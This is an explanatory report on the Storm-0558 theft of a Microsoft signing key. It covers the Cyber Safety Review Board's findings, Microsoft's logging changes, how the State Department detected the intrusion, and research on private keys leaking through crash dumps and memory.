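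The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul, on seven grounds. Four were failings connected with the two intrusions: the series of avoidable errors, Microsoft's failure to notice on its own that it had lost the key, the absence of controls that other providers had, and the compromised laptop. The fifth was the late correction of the September post. The sixth was a separate intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, in which a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard entered Microsoft's corporate email and later some of its source code. The seventh was Microsoft's importance to national security and the economy.

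These grounds differ in strength. Microsoft's importance justifies holding the company to a high standard, but it isn't evidence that the company fell below it. The Board had not investigated the Russian intrusion, which was outside its remit. The strongest ground is the avoidable errors, especially the halted key rotation, because Microsoft had a known safeguard and chose to switch it off. The Board accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable alone, and based its conclusion on the pattern. It did not report asking engineers how they weighed security against other work, though their answers would have been more direct evidence of the company's culture.

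The Board quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all Microsoft staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features, and concluded that the company had drifted away from this. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors publish a reform plan with specific dates. It also suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new features until it had made substantial improvements.

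Rob Joyce, who had represented the NSA on the Board, was somewhat warmer towards Microsoft. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) credited the company with significant effort to clear up old, neglected systems. He also repeated the finding that its decisions had given enterprise security too low a priority, and called this a root cause. "Root cause" here means the reason Microsoft was vulnerable, and does not establish how the key was stolen.

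### Microsoft's response

Microsoft accepted the Board's findings. In his written testimony of June 2024, Smith said that 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, four of them to Microsoft alone, and that the company was acting on all 16 and had added 18 objectives of its own. This work was part of the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme that Microsoft had begun in November 2023 and now staffed with the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. Microsoft was moving its consumer and enterprise keys to a new system built on hardware security modules, and reported significant progress on automatic key rotation. It was also adding ways to detect forged tokens wherever its services check tokens.

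At the hearing Smith announced that a third of the individual part of the annual bonus for Microsoft's 16 most senior people, including himself, would depend on cybersecurity alone. Every employee would also have to discuss security in their twice-yearly performance reviews.

The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described Smith as accepting responsibility at some moments and deflecting criticism at others. An exchange in Miller supports this description. Thompson asked why the State Department and not Microsoft had found the intrusion. Smith answered, "that's the way it should work", because no single organisation can see everything. Thompson replied that the government paid Microsoft to find intruders. Smith's answer was reasonable about detection in general, but the Board had criticised Microsoft more specifically for losing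 one of its own most valuable keys and learning of it from a customer.

Some of the committee's criticism went beyond the evidence. The chairman, Mark Green, said the intrusion was not sophisticated and had exploited basic, well-known vulnerabilities. But the Board had called the flaw in the mail system previously unknown, and reported that the FBI and CISA considered the group highly sophisticated, especially in its knowledge of identity systems. The Board's findings suggest that a skilled group took advantage of elementary mistakes.

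Smith's acceptance of responsibility for every finding matters for assigning blame, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence about the theft, because the Board had learned those facts from Microsoft.

### The end of the Board

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, acting Secretary of Homeland Security Benjamine Huffman signed a memo ending the department's advisory committees (Hurley, 2025). According to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, the memo's stated purpose was "eliminating the misuse of resources", and it immediately ended all memberships on several committees, including the Board. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone and internet networks, and the dismissals stopped that review before it produced a report.

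The dismissals left open whether the government would appoint new members. Greene (2025), who was a member when the dismissals came, described the Board that September as "at a fork in the road" in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* and urged the administration to keep the structure and improve on it. In *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*, Barnabi reported that senators including Mark Warner of Virginia had asked the department to re-establish the Board.

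In September 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a bill from Senator Ed Markey for a federal board that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a second, bipartisan bill. These proposals suggest that the Cyber Safety Review Board has not come back.

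None of the Board's 25 recommendations required Microsoft to report what became of its 46 hypotheses about the stolen key. Smith promised the House committee that Microsoft would keep it informed of progress on the recommendations, but that promise did not cover the hypotheses. The Board could question Microsoft about the key in interviews and in writing, but it has had no members since January 2025.

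## What customers' logs and outside analysts revealed

Some of the evidence about the intrusion came from outside Microsoft's internal records. The State Department had a log of what had opened its mail, the government obtained a copy of a server that Storm-0558 had rented, and anyone could examine the public keys that Microsoft published. These sources show fairly well how the group used the 2016 key in the spring of 2023, but not how it got the key. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) dates the theft to late 2021 but offers no evidence for this. The Cyber Safety Review Board, on which CISA had a seat, had found the date unknown the year before. Late 2021 also doesn't fit the group's known break-in at Microsoft, which ended in August 2021.

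### How the State Department noticed

Exchange Online can write a log entry called MailItemsAccessed when a person or program opens messages in a mailbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, when desktop Outlook downloads a folder, the system writes one entry for the whole folder, because an entry for each message would make the log enormous. When a program fetches a single message, the system records that message's identifier and groups all such fetches within two minutes into one entry. The entries also give the computer's IP address, the user's name and the software involved.

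This log records access to mail, including access by an intruder with a forged token. The State Department's security team had three years' experience of unusual mailbox access. The team used the log to list every application that read the department's mail and learn how each one normally behaved. It then wrote rules that raised an alert when activity departed from this baseline, and named one of them "Big Yellow Taxi".

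CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) reports that the suspicious log entries carried the identifier of an application that did not normally access mail on the victim's systems. Suppose an ambassador's staff read mail only in Outlook, and one morning an application that had never opened mail before fetches forty of the ambassador's messages. Even though the username is correct and the token's signature is valid, a rule that checks which application is reading the mail would raise an alert.

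The team noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023 and saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts on Friday, 16 June. (CISA later dated the alert to the 15th.) The rule had raised false alarms before, so the activity could have been innocent, and the department rated the event as only moderate. It still investigated and told Microsoft that Friday. By 19 June it had found that the group had entered six accounts, including those of staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

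The group got into six more of the department's accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the intrusion had been detected. The department learned of a thirteenth compromised account only by analysing the rented server, whose contents a US hosting company had handed over under legal process.

The department could write its rule because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, which included Purview Audit (Premium). Customers without that product could not see MailItemsAccessed. The Board found that few of the other victims, if any, had a similar licence. It also heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. CISA and FBI knew of no other log that would have exposed the activity. The discovery therefore depended on a customer that had paid for the log and had staff with the time and skill to study it.

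### CISA's imitation of the mail theft

CISA tested whether the group could have taken the mail without leaving MailItemsAccessed entries. It could not forge tokens without the 2016 key, so it generated similar ones in Outlook Web Access and used them to fetch mail through the same programming interface the group had used. Investigators later examined the group's tools and confirmed that the test had matched the group's method in everything except the forgery. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed data.

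This is some of the best evidence in the case, because CISA ran the experiment itself and could compare it with the real tools. But it covers only the method the group used, and a victim without the licence would still have seen nothing. The log may also have had gaps. Petri's older article *Interpreting the Office 365 MailItemsAccessed Audit Event* describes a limit on these entries. If a mailbox produced more than a thousand in a day, no more were recorded for it for 24 hours. Microsoft said this happened to fewer than 1% of mailboxes, and its current documentation does not mention the limit. If the limit still applied in 2023, a thief downloading mail in bulk could have triggered it, though only after leaving a thousand entries.

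In its technical analysis of 14 July, Microsoft (2023) described Storm-0558 as keenly aware of its targets' logging policies. The group may have known about the log and counted on hardly anyone reading it.

### The stolen key as a tracer

Microsoft's investigators compared records of the credentials the group was using inside Exchange Online with the enterprise identity system's logs. The credentials should have derived from tokens that system had issued, but its logs contained no matching tokens. The investigators began to suspect that the group had stolen an enterprise signing key and was forging tokens with it. When they studied the mail activity more closely, they found that the key was a consumer one.

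The stolen key made the group unusually easy to follow. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so any enterprise token signed with this one had to be forged. Microsoft's systems had also stopped signing with the 2016 key altogether, so any consumer token with its signature was forged too. In most email break-ins, investigators have to separate the intruder's activity from the owner's, which can be slow and uncertain when both use the same account. Here Microsoft could search its logs for one key and find only the intruder's activity. The group also kept signing requests with the key after Microsoft had disabled it, which helped investigators. Microsoft told the Board it believed it had determined the exact number of people targeted.

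The method works only for a period when Microsoft was not signing with the key itself, and only as far back as its logs go. Microsoft has not said when its systems stopped using the key. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the certificate published with the key had expired on 4 April 2021, so signing may have stopped around then. If the group already had the key in, say, 2019 and forged tokens for Hotmail accounts, those tokens would have had the same kind of signature as genuine ones. Microsoft could have told them apart only by checking each token against a record of what it had issued.

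The Board's dates, which put the key's revocation on 24 June and the discovery of the forged signatures on 26 June, remain unreconciled. The Board gave two sources for 24 June. One is anonymous, and the other is Microsoft's analysis of 14 July, which does not list that date among the company's countermeasures. The steps that Microsoft did list were these:

- On 26 June it stopped the group from renewing its tokens in Outlook Web Access.
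- On 27 June it blocked tokens signed with the 2016 key there, which ended the access to enterprise mail.
- On 29 June it finished replacing the key.
- On 3 July it blocked the use of the key for all affected consumer accounts.

Wiz found some outside support for Microsoft's dates by comparing old copies of Microsoft's public key list in the Internet Archive, which showed that the key had disappeared from the list between 27 June and 5 July. But CISA repeated the 24 June date in 2025, possibly taking it from the Board, and the last break-ins at the State Department happened no later than that day, so some measure may have taken effect then. The difference matters to the victims because, on Microsoft's dates, the group could have kept using forged tokens for enterprise mail until 27 June and for some personal accounts until 3 July.

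### What the victims could not check

In its first public statement, Microsoft (2023) said that the group had gained access to customers' email from 15 May. Microsoft's 30-day logs could have missed earlier forgeries, but its records of the group's servers give the date some support. Its first sighting of a server that the group used to replay tokens was on 15 May, but it had sightings of the group's other servers from as early as 9 March, so a 30-day limit cannot explain all of its dates. However, Microsoft wrote that the group had "shifted" to the new servers by 15 May, so the group may have used forged tokens through the older ones before then.

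The Commerce Department had no log of its own to compare with what Microsoft told it. On 23 June, Microsoft told the department that the group had entered its mail and taken data on 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. When the department asked for the relevant logs, Microsoft gave it some data and switched on premium logging, which recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft said that some of its information came from logs available only to its own teams. The department asked for those too, and received parts of its audit log and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Board found that the incomplete data had kept the department from fully assessing the damage.

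The reason Microsoft could not supply more is unclear. The Board wrote that the company had never collected the detailed history, because the department did not have the licence at the time. But according to CISA, Microsoft identified the victims by searching for MailItemsAccessed events with unexpected application identifiers, and hardly any of the victims had paid for that log. So either Microsoft held such events for customers who could not see them, or it found most of the victims in some other way, such as by searching for the key's signature. If the first explanation is right, the history existed and Microsoft did not hand all of it over.

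The British victims did not have the premium logging either, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which supports public bodies and important companies, could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity in their accounts. Microsoft's initial advice led the NCSC to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from people's devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. The NCSC spent two days collecting as many victims' devices as it could, but this did not confirm the theory. It also had to decide whether to shut down the compromised system or leave it running to learn more. Microsoft first reported three affected British accounts, and in July it notified 63 prominent people in Britain whom the group had targeted or compromised.

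People with personal accounts depended entirely on such notices, and some took them for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link, and learned of the intrusion from the FBI a month later.

Microsoft's September 2023 post suggested that the key had leaked in 2021, which gave customers reason to search their logs back to April of that year for earlier misuse. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), worked out how far back they could search. Customers on the basic enterprise licence, E3, could no longer see anything from before June 2023. Those on E5, the commercial counterpart of the State Department's licence, could see back to September 2022. Only an E5 customer that had set up its logging correctly before April 2021, or had been copying its logs to another system since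 then, could search the whole period. For nearly all other customers, finding no trace of the group in 2021 or 2022 would be little evidence that it hadn't used the key against them.

### How much else the key could open

Microsoft said in July 2023 that it had seen the group use forged tokens only on Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com. Wiz examined which other applications would have accepted the tokens. Its researchers worked from public material, without access to Microsoft's systems. Microsoft publishes a separate list of trusted keys for each broad type of application, and each application checks a token's signature against the list for its own type.

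The analysts first had to identify the stolen key. In the archived lists, they found a key that had been there since at least 2016 and had vanished around the time Microsoft said it replaced the stolen one. Its certificate dated from 5 April 2016, and the certificate's thumbprint, a short code computed from its contents, matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. That match makes the identification practically certain.

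The researchers then looked up which lists had included the key. Every row except the last is for the newer version of Microsoft's sign-in protocol, 2.0.

| Type of application | Would it have accepted a token signed with the 2016 key? |
|---|---|
| For personal accounts only | Yes |
| For both personal and organisational accounts | Yes, for personal accounts; for organisational accounts too, if the developer had left out the check on the token's issuer |
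| For accounts from any organisation | Only if the developer had set it to use the wrong key list |
| For one organisation's accounts | No |
| Any application using version 1.0 of the protocol | No |

The affected applications included Microsoft's SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, as well as other companies' services that let people log in with a Microsoft account. Wiz thought millions of applications were potentially vulnerable. It also pointed out that the danger could continue after the key was cancelled. An intruder who had already used a forged token to enter an application might have created another way in, and an application that stored an old copy of the key list would keep trusting the key until it updated the list.

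An application's owner could look for the key's identifier in the header of each token received, but few could do so because most applications do not log the full token or the key that signed it. Microsoft's records of issued tokens would not show the forged ones, because the group made them on its own machines.

Microsoft replied that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild", in a statement quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*. This does not contradict Wiz, whose claim was about what the key could do, and which had thanked Microsoft's staff for helping to make sure its analysis was technically accurate. Microsoft could search its own logs for forged tokens in SharePoint or Teams, and it told the Board that extensive log analysis and direct tracking of the group had made it confident that only Exchange Online was involved. The reply is less reassuring for other companies' applications,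 which can download the public keys and check tokens themselves, so Microsoft may have no record of the tokens they accepted.

Wiz sells cloud security products and so benefits from alarm about the cloud, but the Board agreed with its main point that the group could have used the key on other Microsoft and outside applications if it had chosen to. CISA also found that Microsoft's public statements did not make clear what else the key had allowed. There is still no public evidence that the group used the key on anything other than mail.

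### The dispute over paid logs

The State Department found the intrusion with a log that most customers could not see unless they paid more, which quickly embarrassed Microsoft. Objections to the extra charge predated the intrusion. CISA said its staff had spent several years identifying logs that were critical for detecting attacks but cost extra on Microsoft's basic enterprise licence, and that it had been discussing them with the company for about a year. In *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins*, Eric Goldstein, who represented CISA on the Board, called charging extra for such logs "a recipe for inadequate visibility" into incidents.

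Microsoft gave way on 19 July 2023, eight days after disclosing the intrusion. *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard-tier customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no additional cost. Microsoft would also keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. It said logs do not themselves prevent attacks, and that customers differ in how much they want to store and for how long.

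This argument has some merit, because logs are expensive to store and analyze. In *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook*, Casey Kahsen of Microsoft (ckahsen, 2024) warned government customers that the change could increase the log data flowing into their security tools up to tenfold, and that they should plan for the costs. But that is a better argument for letting customers choose what to store than for charging them to see who has read their mail. The weakness in this case was also in Microsoft's own system, which customers could not fix. The Board wrote that "This course of business should stop," referring to the practice of selling detailed logs as an extra.

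Microsoft began the change in September 2023 and finished the worldwide rollout in June 2024. According to Office 365 for IT Pros (2023), the company said Office 365 E3 customers would not get MailItemsAccessed until the summer of 2024. In February 2024 Microsoft said the remaining US government customers would have the new logs within about 30 days. In January 2025 customers on some small-business licences still had to switch auditing on themselves, and even large customers had to switch on two logs that record what users search for. By May 2026 Microsoft listed MailItemsAccessed as a standard feature, on by default for E3 and E5 customers.

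The new default of 180 days roughly matches the six-month minimum that the Board recommended for all cloud providers. But federal rules require agencies to keep Microsoft audit logs for twelve months in active storage and a further eighteen in cheaper, slower storage, so an agency on the standard tier has to copy its logs elsewhere to comply. Microsoft keeps premium customers' logs for a year by default and offers up to ten years.

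The Board also wanted customers to get a free log entry whenever the provider's own staff or systems opened their data, and asked the government to build this into its approval scheme for cloud services. These logs would cover only the customers' data, so they wouldn't show customers who had read the signing keys, which belong to the provider.

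## Studies of secrets left in memory and crash dumps

Neither the customers' logs nor the group's rented server showed how the 2016 key got out of Microsoft. As a result, much of the support for the crash dump theory comes from general knowledge of how computers work. Researchers can test two parts of the theory without access to Microsoft's systems: whether secrets such as private keys end up in dumps, and whether software meant to remove or detect them there can fail. They have studied these questions since the late 1990s and found that both happen.

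### How a private key gets into a dump

When a signing program starts, it reads the private key from a file or key store into a buffer, a stretch of memory for incoming data. It then decodes the key into numbers and puts these on the heap, where a program keeps data it will need for a while. For an RSA key, the numbers include *n*, *e* and *d*, and normally also the two primes whose product is *n*, because they make signing faster. Each time the program signs a token, it puts intermediate results on the stack, a scratch area for running functions, and in the processor's registers, which hold the few values it is working on. Memory may then contain several copies of the key or of parts of it, although the program needs only one.

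*The persistence of memory* (2009), a paper on recovering keys from computers as evidence, points out that it is hard to encrypt data on standard hardware without keeping a working copy of the key in memory. The same is true of signing, so a service that signs in software all day will have the key in memory whenever it fails. Microsoft's theory assumed that its signing program held the key this way.

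Broadwell, Harren and Sastry wrote in *Scrash* (2003) that remote crash reports usually contained the registers, some or all of the stack, and sometimes the heap. A small dump that omits the heap will normally miss the main copy of a key, but it can still include secrets from the stack, where they found a password in one of their tests. A full dump of the program also includes the heap, and with it the key and any leftover copies. A whole-system dump adds copies in other programs and in the operating system's buffers.

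Computers also save copies of their entire memory when nothing has gone wrong. A laptop writes its memory to disk when it hibernates, and an operator can suspend a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) by writing its entire state to a file. A program can ask the operating system to keep the memory holding a key off the disk. In *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation* (2004), Chow, Pfaff and colleagues noted that hibernation writes that memory to disk anyway, and that suspending a virtual machine does the same without the program or its operating system detecting it.

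### How long copies survive

When a program finishes with a piece of memory, it *frees* that memory so other data can be stored there. The old contents stay until something overwrites them, and a dump written in the meantime can include them.

To find out how far a secret spreads in this way, Chow and colleagues built TaintBochs, a simulated computer that could flag any byte of memory. When someone typed a password, the simulator flagged its bytes, and then anything the simulated processor copied or computed from flagged bytes. This found copies that a text search would have missed, because the password changed form on its way from keyboard to screen. It appeared as keyboard codes, ordinary text and the codes of the window system, and some software stored it as a series of one-letter strings.

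The researchers logged in to Yahoo Mail with the Mozilla browser, sent a password to an Apache web server running a short Perl script, and typed an administrator's password inside the text editor Emacs. Each time, copies of the password remained in memory after the software had finished with it, in buffers, strings and queues of old keystrokes. Emacs had a command that would display the password if someone used it soon enough. Windows 2000 kept at least two copies after an ordinary login. Programmers often didn't know they were making copies. Mozilla, for instance, duplicated a string just to compare it with another. Changing Mozilla to erase strings when it discarded them halved the amount of leftover string data.

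These were passwords, and people who write cryptographic software take more care. Their usual precaution is to write zeros over a key just before freeing its memory. But compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, are designed to drop steps that cannot affect a program's results. Because the program never reads the zeros, compilers from Borland, Microsoft and the GNU project dropped the step that wrote them. Chow and colleagues reported that experienced programmers had failed to guard against this in a variety of cryptographic libraries.

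A year later, in *Shredding Your Garbage* (2005), Chow, Pfaff and colleagues measured how long data stays in memory after it is freed, using computers on which they and their coworkers did everyday work. On Linux, their program filled 64 megabytes of memory with 20-byte "stamps", each carrying a serial number and a checksum, then freed the memory and quit. Windows erases the freed memory of ordinary programs when the machine is idle, so there they passed a 4-megabyte buffer of stamps through the operating system's own memory, which Windows did not clear at any predictable time. A daily scan of the whole memory counted the stamps still intact.

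Just after the filling, 2 to 4 megabytes of stamps remained. After 14 days, between 23 kilobytes and 3 megabytes remained, depending on the machine. The lowest figure came from a Linux server, which still had about 7 kilobytes after 28 days. Each prime in an RSA key of a common size takes up 128 bytes, so 23 kilobytes has room for about 180 of them. This somewhat overstates how many primes would survive, because a 20-byte stamp can survive in a gap too small for a prime. Most of the long-lived stamps sat in unused space between blocks of data, where nothing overwrote them. Restarting a machine without cutting its power left most of the memory intact, and some ThinkPad laptops kept many stamps even after 30 seconds with the power off.

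How long data survives in memory varies a great deal between systems. *The persistence of memory* mentions results in which single pages of memory could be found for no more than two hours after a program first claimed them. Chow and colleagues also showed that a system can greatly shorten survival times by erasing memory whenever a program frees it, which slowed most of their workloads by roughly 1%.

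A signing key in daily use has a working copy in memory anyway, so leftover copies matter more when software tries to remove the key from a crash dump. If the software erases the key only at its expected address, copies elsewhere will remain.

### Removing secrets from a dump

Scrash, the system that Broadwell and colleagues built at Berkeley, deals with forgotten copies by controlling where a secret can go. (Their funding included a grant from Microsoft.) It works in four steps:

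1. The programmer marks the variables that receive secrets, such as the one that holds a password.
2. An analysis tool follows every assignment in the source code and marks all other variables that a secret could reach.
3. Scrash rewrites the program to keep the marked variables in a region of memory apart from everything else.
4. After a crash, a cleaning program finds this region in the dump and overwrites all of it with the letter X.

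The researchers tried this on the OpenSSH client, a program for logging in to remote computers, using the password "abracadabra". They crashed the ordinary client and found the password in the dump. When they crashed the rewritten client, the password was in the separate region, and the cleaning program then removed it. In a speed test with a related program, copying a 100-megabyte file took 6% longer than before, whereas an earlier design had added 33%.

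For engineers, the loss of information was a bigger drawback than the loss of speed. The analysis marked 59% of the client's stack variables as possibly secret, and nearly 98% of its requests for heap memory in a short session were for such data. For J-Pilot, a desktop organiser, the figures were 10% and 27%. The researchers argued that the data left in the client's dump, mainly the state of the connection, was what an engineer would need. This may well be right for a login program, but a fault in a signing program could lie in the code that handles the key, and an engineer investigating it would have reason to want the data that the cleaning removes.

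Scrash also leaves gaps. It can't rewrite certain functions, so it prints a warning and leaves the programmer to fix them. It doesn't remove indirect clues, such as a record of which branch the program took after testing the first letter of a password. And it cleans a dump that already exists, so the file contains the secrets for a time. Broadwell and colleagues suggested building the cleaning into the operating system, so that it would always finish before the dump reached the disk. Without that guarantee, the cleaning is open to a race condition like the one Microsoft first blamed.

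Another approach is to delete whatever looks private. A patent application from September 2011, listed on uspto.report, describes a "triage dump" in which software overwrites values characteristic of personal information. This should work fairly well for email addresses, which have a recognisable form, but less well for binary private keys, which don't.

Secrets still turned up in crash reports long after these ideas were available. *Crashing Privacy* (2018) examined six years of a web browser's crash reports and found more than 20,000 session and token identifiers, 600 passwords and 9,000 email addresses. These counts don't show how often crash reports leak secrets, and many of the identifiers had presumably expired. But a valid session identifier, like a stolen token, can let its holder into an account without a password, so an attacker would have had reason to steal these reports.

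### Scanning for any key and searching for one

If cleaning fails, credential scanning is supposed to detect the secret afterwards. Scanners commonly search for text in a known format. For example, Amazon's long-term access keys start with the letters AKIA, and a private key saved as a text file usually starts with a line identifying it as one. Once a program has loaded and decoded the private key, that line is no longer attached, so the key is a run of binary data with no marker showing where it starts.

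Scanners can miss even text if a program stores it in an unexpected way. Andrelia, a security blogger, searched dumps of Java programs and found Amazon keys with a null character between letters. A person could see the letters AKIA, but the blogger could not use the standard scanner Trufflehog on the keys directly. One blogger's experience is weak evidence about scanners in general, though it agrees with what Chow and colleagues found about passwords.

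Shamir and van Someren (1999), in *Playing 'Hide and Seek' with Stored Keys*, proposed searching for keys by their lack of pattern. Text and program code are repetitive, so a good key stands out as a patch of unusual disorder. Simple statistics can detect the patch, and it is even visible when the data is displayed as a picture. One way to measure disorder is to slide a 64-byte window along the file and count the different byte values inside it. On average, 64 random bytes contain about 57 of the 256 possible values, while the same length of English text has perhaps 20. There may be a key wherever the count is high.

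Compressed and encrypted data look as random as keys do. A server that handles encrypted traffic will have a lot of such data in memory, so engineers would soon ignore a scanner that flagged every random patch in its dumps. Microsoft's admission that its scanning had limitations is therefore easy to believe.

Looking for one known key is a much easier task, because the public half provides an exact test. Take a toy key with *n* = 3233. An investigator knows this number, which is public, but not the two primes that produce it. He has a dump that contains the numbers 12, 200, 61 and 90, and he divides 3233 by each:

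| Number in the dump | Remainder when it divides 3233 |
|---|---|
| 12 | 5 |
| 200 | 33 |
| 61 | 0 |
| 90 | 83 |

The zero remainder shows that 61 is one of the primes. Dividing 3233 by 61 gives the other, 53. The investigator can then work out *d* from the two primes and the public number *e*, which gives him the private key without his having known in advance what it looked like.

With a real key of 2,048 bits, each prime is 128 bytes long. The investigator treats the first 128 bytes of the dump as one large number, tests whether it divides *n*, then moves along by one byte and tries again. Each block is also tested with its bytes reversed, since many computers store numbers that way. Testing both orders across a one-gigabyte dump takes about two billion divisions, a modest job for an ordinary computer. False alarms are practically impossible, because only the two primes divide *n*, apart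 from 1 and *n* itself. If the dump contains *d* but neither prime, a slower test is to sign a sample number with each candidate and check the result with the public key.

The division test needs only the public number. Microsoft could also have searched for the exact bytes of its private key, but every machine doing the scanning would have needed a copy of the key. Old copies of Microsoft's published key list still exist, so even an outsider who came across a suspicious dump could use the division test to check it for the 2016 key.

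The test can miss a key in a compressed or encrypted dump unless the investigator decompresses or decrypts it first. It can also miss a key in a raw copy of a whole machine's memory if the prime is split between two pages. Programs use memory in pages, often of 4,096 bytes, which may not be next to each other in the copy. A prime placed at random would straddle two pages about 3% of the time. More seriously, even a perfect test can't find a key in a dump that someone has deleted, and this limit applies equally to Microsoft's scan of its own network.

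### Leaks from dumps and running programs since 2022

Engineers used to treat crash dumps casually. In the early 2000s, Dr. Watson, the Windows crash reporter, saved detailed reports in a folder that every user of the computer could read. On Solaris, a file server wrote dumps containing passwords to a place where anonymous visitors could download them. Crash handlers are more careful now, but researchers still find ways to bypass their protections.

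In 2025, the security company Qualys found two such flaws on Linux, where a crash dump is called a core dump, and described them in *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025). CVE-2025-5054 affected Apport, the crash handler on Ubuntu, and CVE-2025-4598 affected systemd-coredump, the default on Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. Some Linux programs run with more rights than the person who starts them, for instance to check a password against a protected file, so that person should not be able to read their dumps. But both handlers had a race condition. If an attacker replaced the crashed program with a harmless one quickly enough, the handler examined the wrong program and gave the attacker the dump of the original.

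Qualys' researchers used this to obtain password hashes, scrambled versions of passwords against which an attacker can test guesses. With a related attack on background services, they recovered half of the private key that an OpenSSH server uses to prove its identity. Half a key is not enough to impersonate the server, but the researchers thought the attack could certainly be improved. Galland (2025), in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*, rated the severity of the flaws at only 4.7 out of 10, because an attacker must already have access to the machine and the method is complicated.

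Fixes came out on or shortly after 29 May 2025, and the Linux kernel gained a feature that lets handlers detect the swap. Researchers had exploited much the same race in Apport several times between 2015 and 2021. Apport's developers had added checks against it, but one part of the program ran before those checks. Engineers who know about a fault in dump handling and have already repaired it can therefore still leave it open somewhere else.

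These flaws resemble Microsoft's corrected account in one respect, since the race affected who could get at a dump but not what was in it. But the attacker's position was very different. Qualys' researchers caused the crashes deliberately, on machines where they already had accounts. To do the same to Microsoft's signing system, Storm-0558 would have had to be inside the signing environment, where Microsoft found no sign of it.

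A thief who has got that far can steal keys without a crash. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests other companies' software, reported in January 2023 that an intruder had extracted encryption keys from a running process. Malware had infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 and stolen the cookie that kept the engineer signed in, so the intruder could pose as the engineer without a password or a second login code. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could get into some of those systems too, and on 22 December copied customers' keys, tokens and other secrets. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the keys from the running process may have let the intruder decrypt it.

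A customer's warning about suspicious activity on 29 December led to the discovery. CircleCI then reconstructed the intrusion from its authentication, network and monitoring tools and from its own and its partners' logs, while the events were only weeks old. The intruder used an engineer's account to go directly to the systems where the keys were in use. Microsoft's hypothesis also involves an engineer's account, but it requires a key to have reached the debugging environment by mistake.

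Many of the latest leaks involve Java programs. Spring Boot, a widely used toolkit for building web services in Java, lets developers download a copy of a running program's heap from a web address. If a company leaves that address open to the internet, strangers can download the copy too.

Cariad, the Volkswagen group's software company, leaked data on 800,000 electric cars, including precise locations for 460,000 of them. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, alerted it to the leak in November 2024. According to Techzine, a memory dump from one of Cariad's applications contained keys to its Amazon cloud storage. Wiz's *Volkswagen data leak through Spring Boot Actuator misconfiguration* (2024) adds that these keys were still active and in plain text.

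NVD's *CVE-2025-48927 Detail* records that attackers exploited an open heap dump address at TeleMessage, a message-archiving service, in May 2025. GCVE's related entry, *CVE-2025-48928* (2025), compares the exposed heap to a core dump and says it would include passwords users had sent earlier. Attackers have evidently learned to look for such files. In July 2026, *Java Spring Boot "heapdump" scans* (Ullrich, 2026) reported that someone was scanning for heap dump addresses and warned that the dumps often include passwords and access keys.

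Programs can also leak pieces of memory without writing a dump. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) describes such a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library used in many programs. The article reported no attacks.

### Why a plausible route is not evidence of the theft

The crash dump theory is technically quite plausible. If Microsoft's signing program had the key in memory, a full dump of that memory would have contained the key. Cleaning could have missed a copy or run too late, and a scanner could easily have overlooked a binary key, all of which are ordinary failures.

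But in the best-documented of these cases, someone could examine a dump or a trail of records. Qualys' researchers made their own dumps, researchers found Cariad's at an open web address, and CircleCI had its logs. Microsoft has no dump to examine for the 2016 key and no log of its theft. Showing that a dump can contain a key doesn't prove that this key was stolen from one.

The same research also makes other explanations more believable. The group could have read the key from a running program, as CircleCI's intruder did, obtained it through a flaw that leaks memory, or found it in a saved copy of a virtual machine. Because the research supports all of these routes, it gives little reason to prefer the crash dump theory.

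To estimate how likely it is that the key leaked through a crash dump, an investigator would need to know whether the dumps from Microsoft's signing system included the whole heap, how often the system crashed while the 2016 key was loaded, and how many of its dumps engineers moved to the debugging environment. The theory is unlikely if the dumps were small and engineers rarely moved them, but if the system regularly wrote full dumps and engineers regularly moved them, the key may have leaked more than once.

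## Why the logs could not show how the key left

Good logs could have shown what studies of computer memory cannot, such as how often the signing system crashed and where engineers moved its crash dumps. Microsoft had no log showing the theft of the 2016 key. Keeping logs longer, as the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended, helps only if the theft was logged in the first place.

### Three kinds of blind spot

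Suppose a letter disappears from an archive. The guard at the door may never have recorded who came and went. He may have kept a record, but the archive threw out the visitors' book after a year. Or the book may still show that a man borrowed box 12 on 3 May, but nobody knew the letter was in that box.

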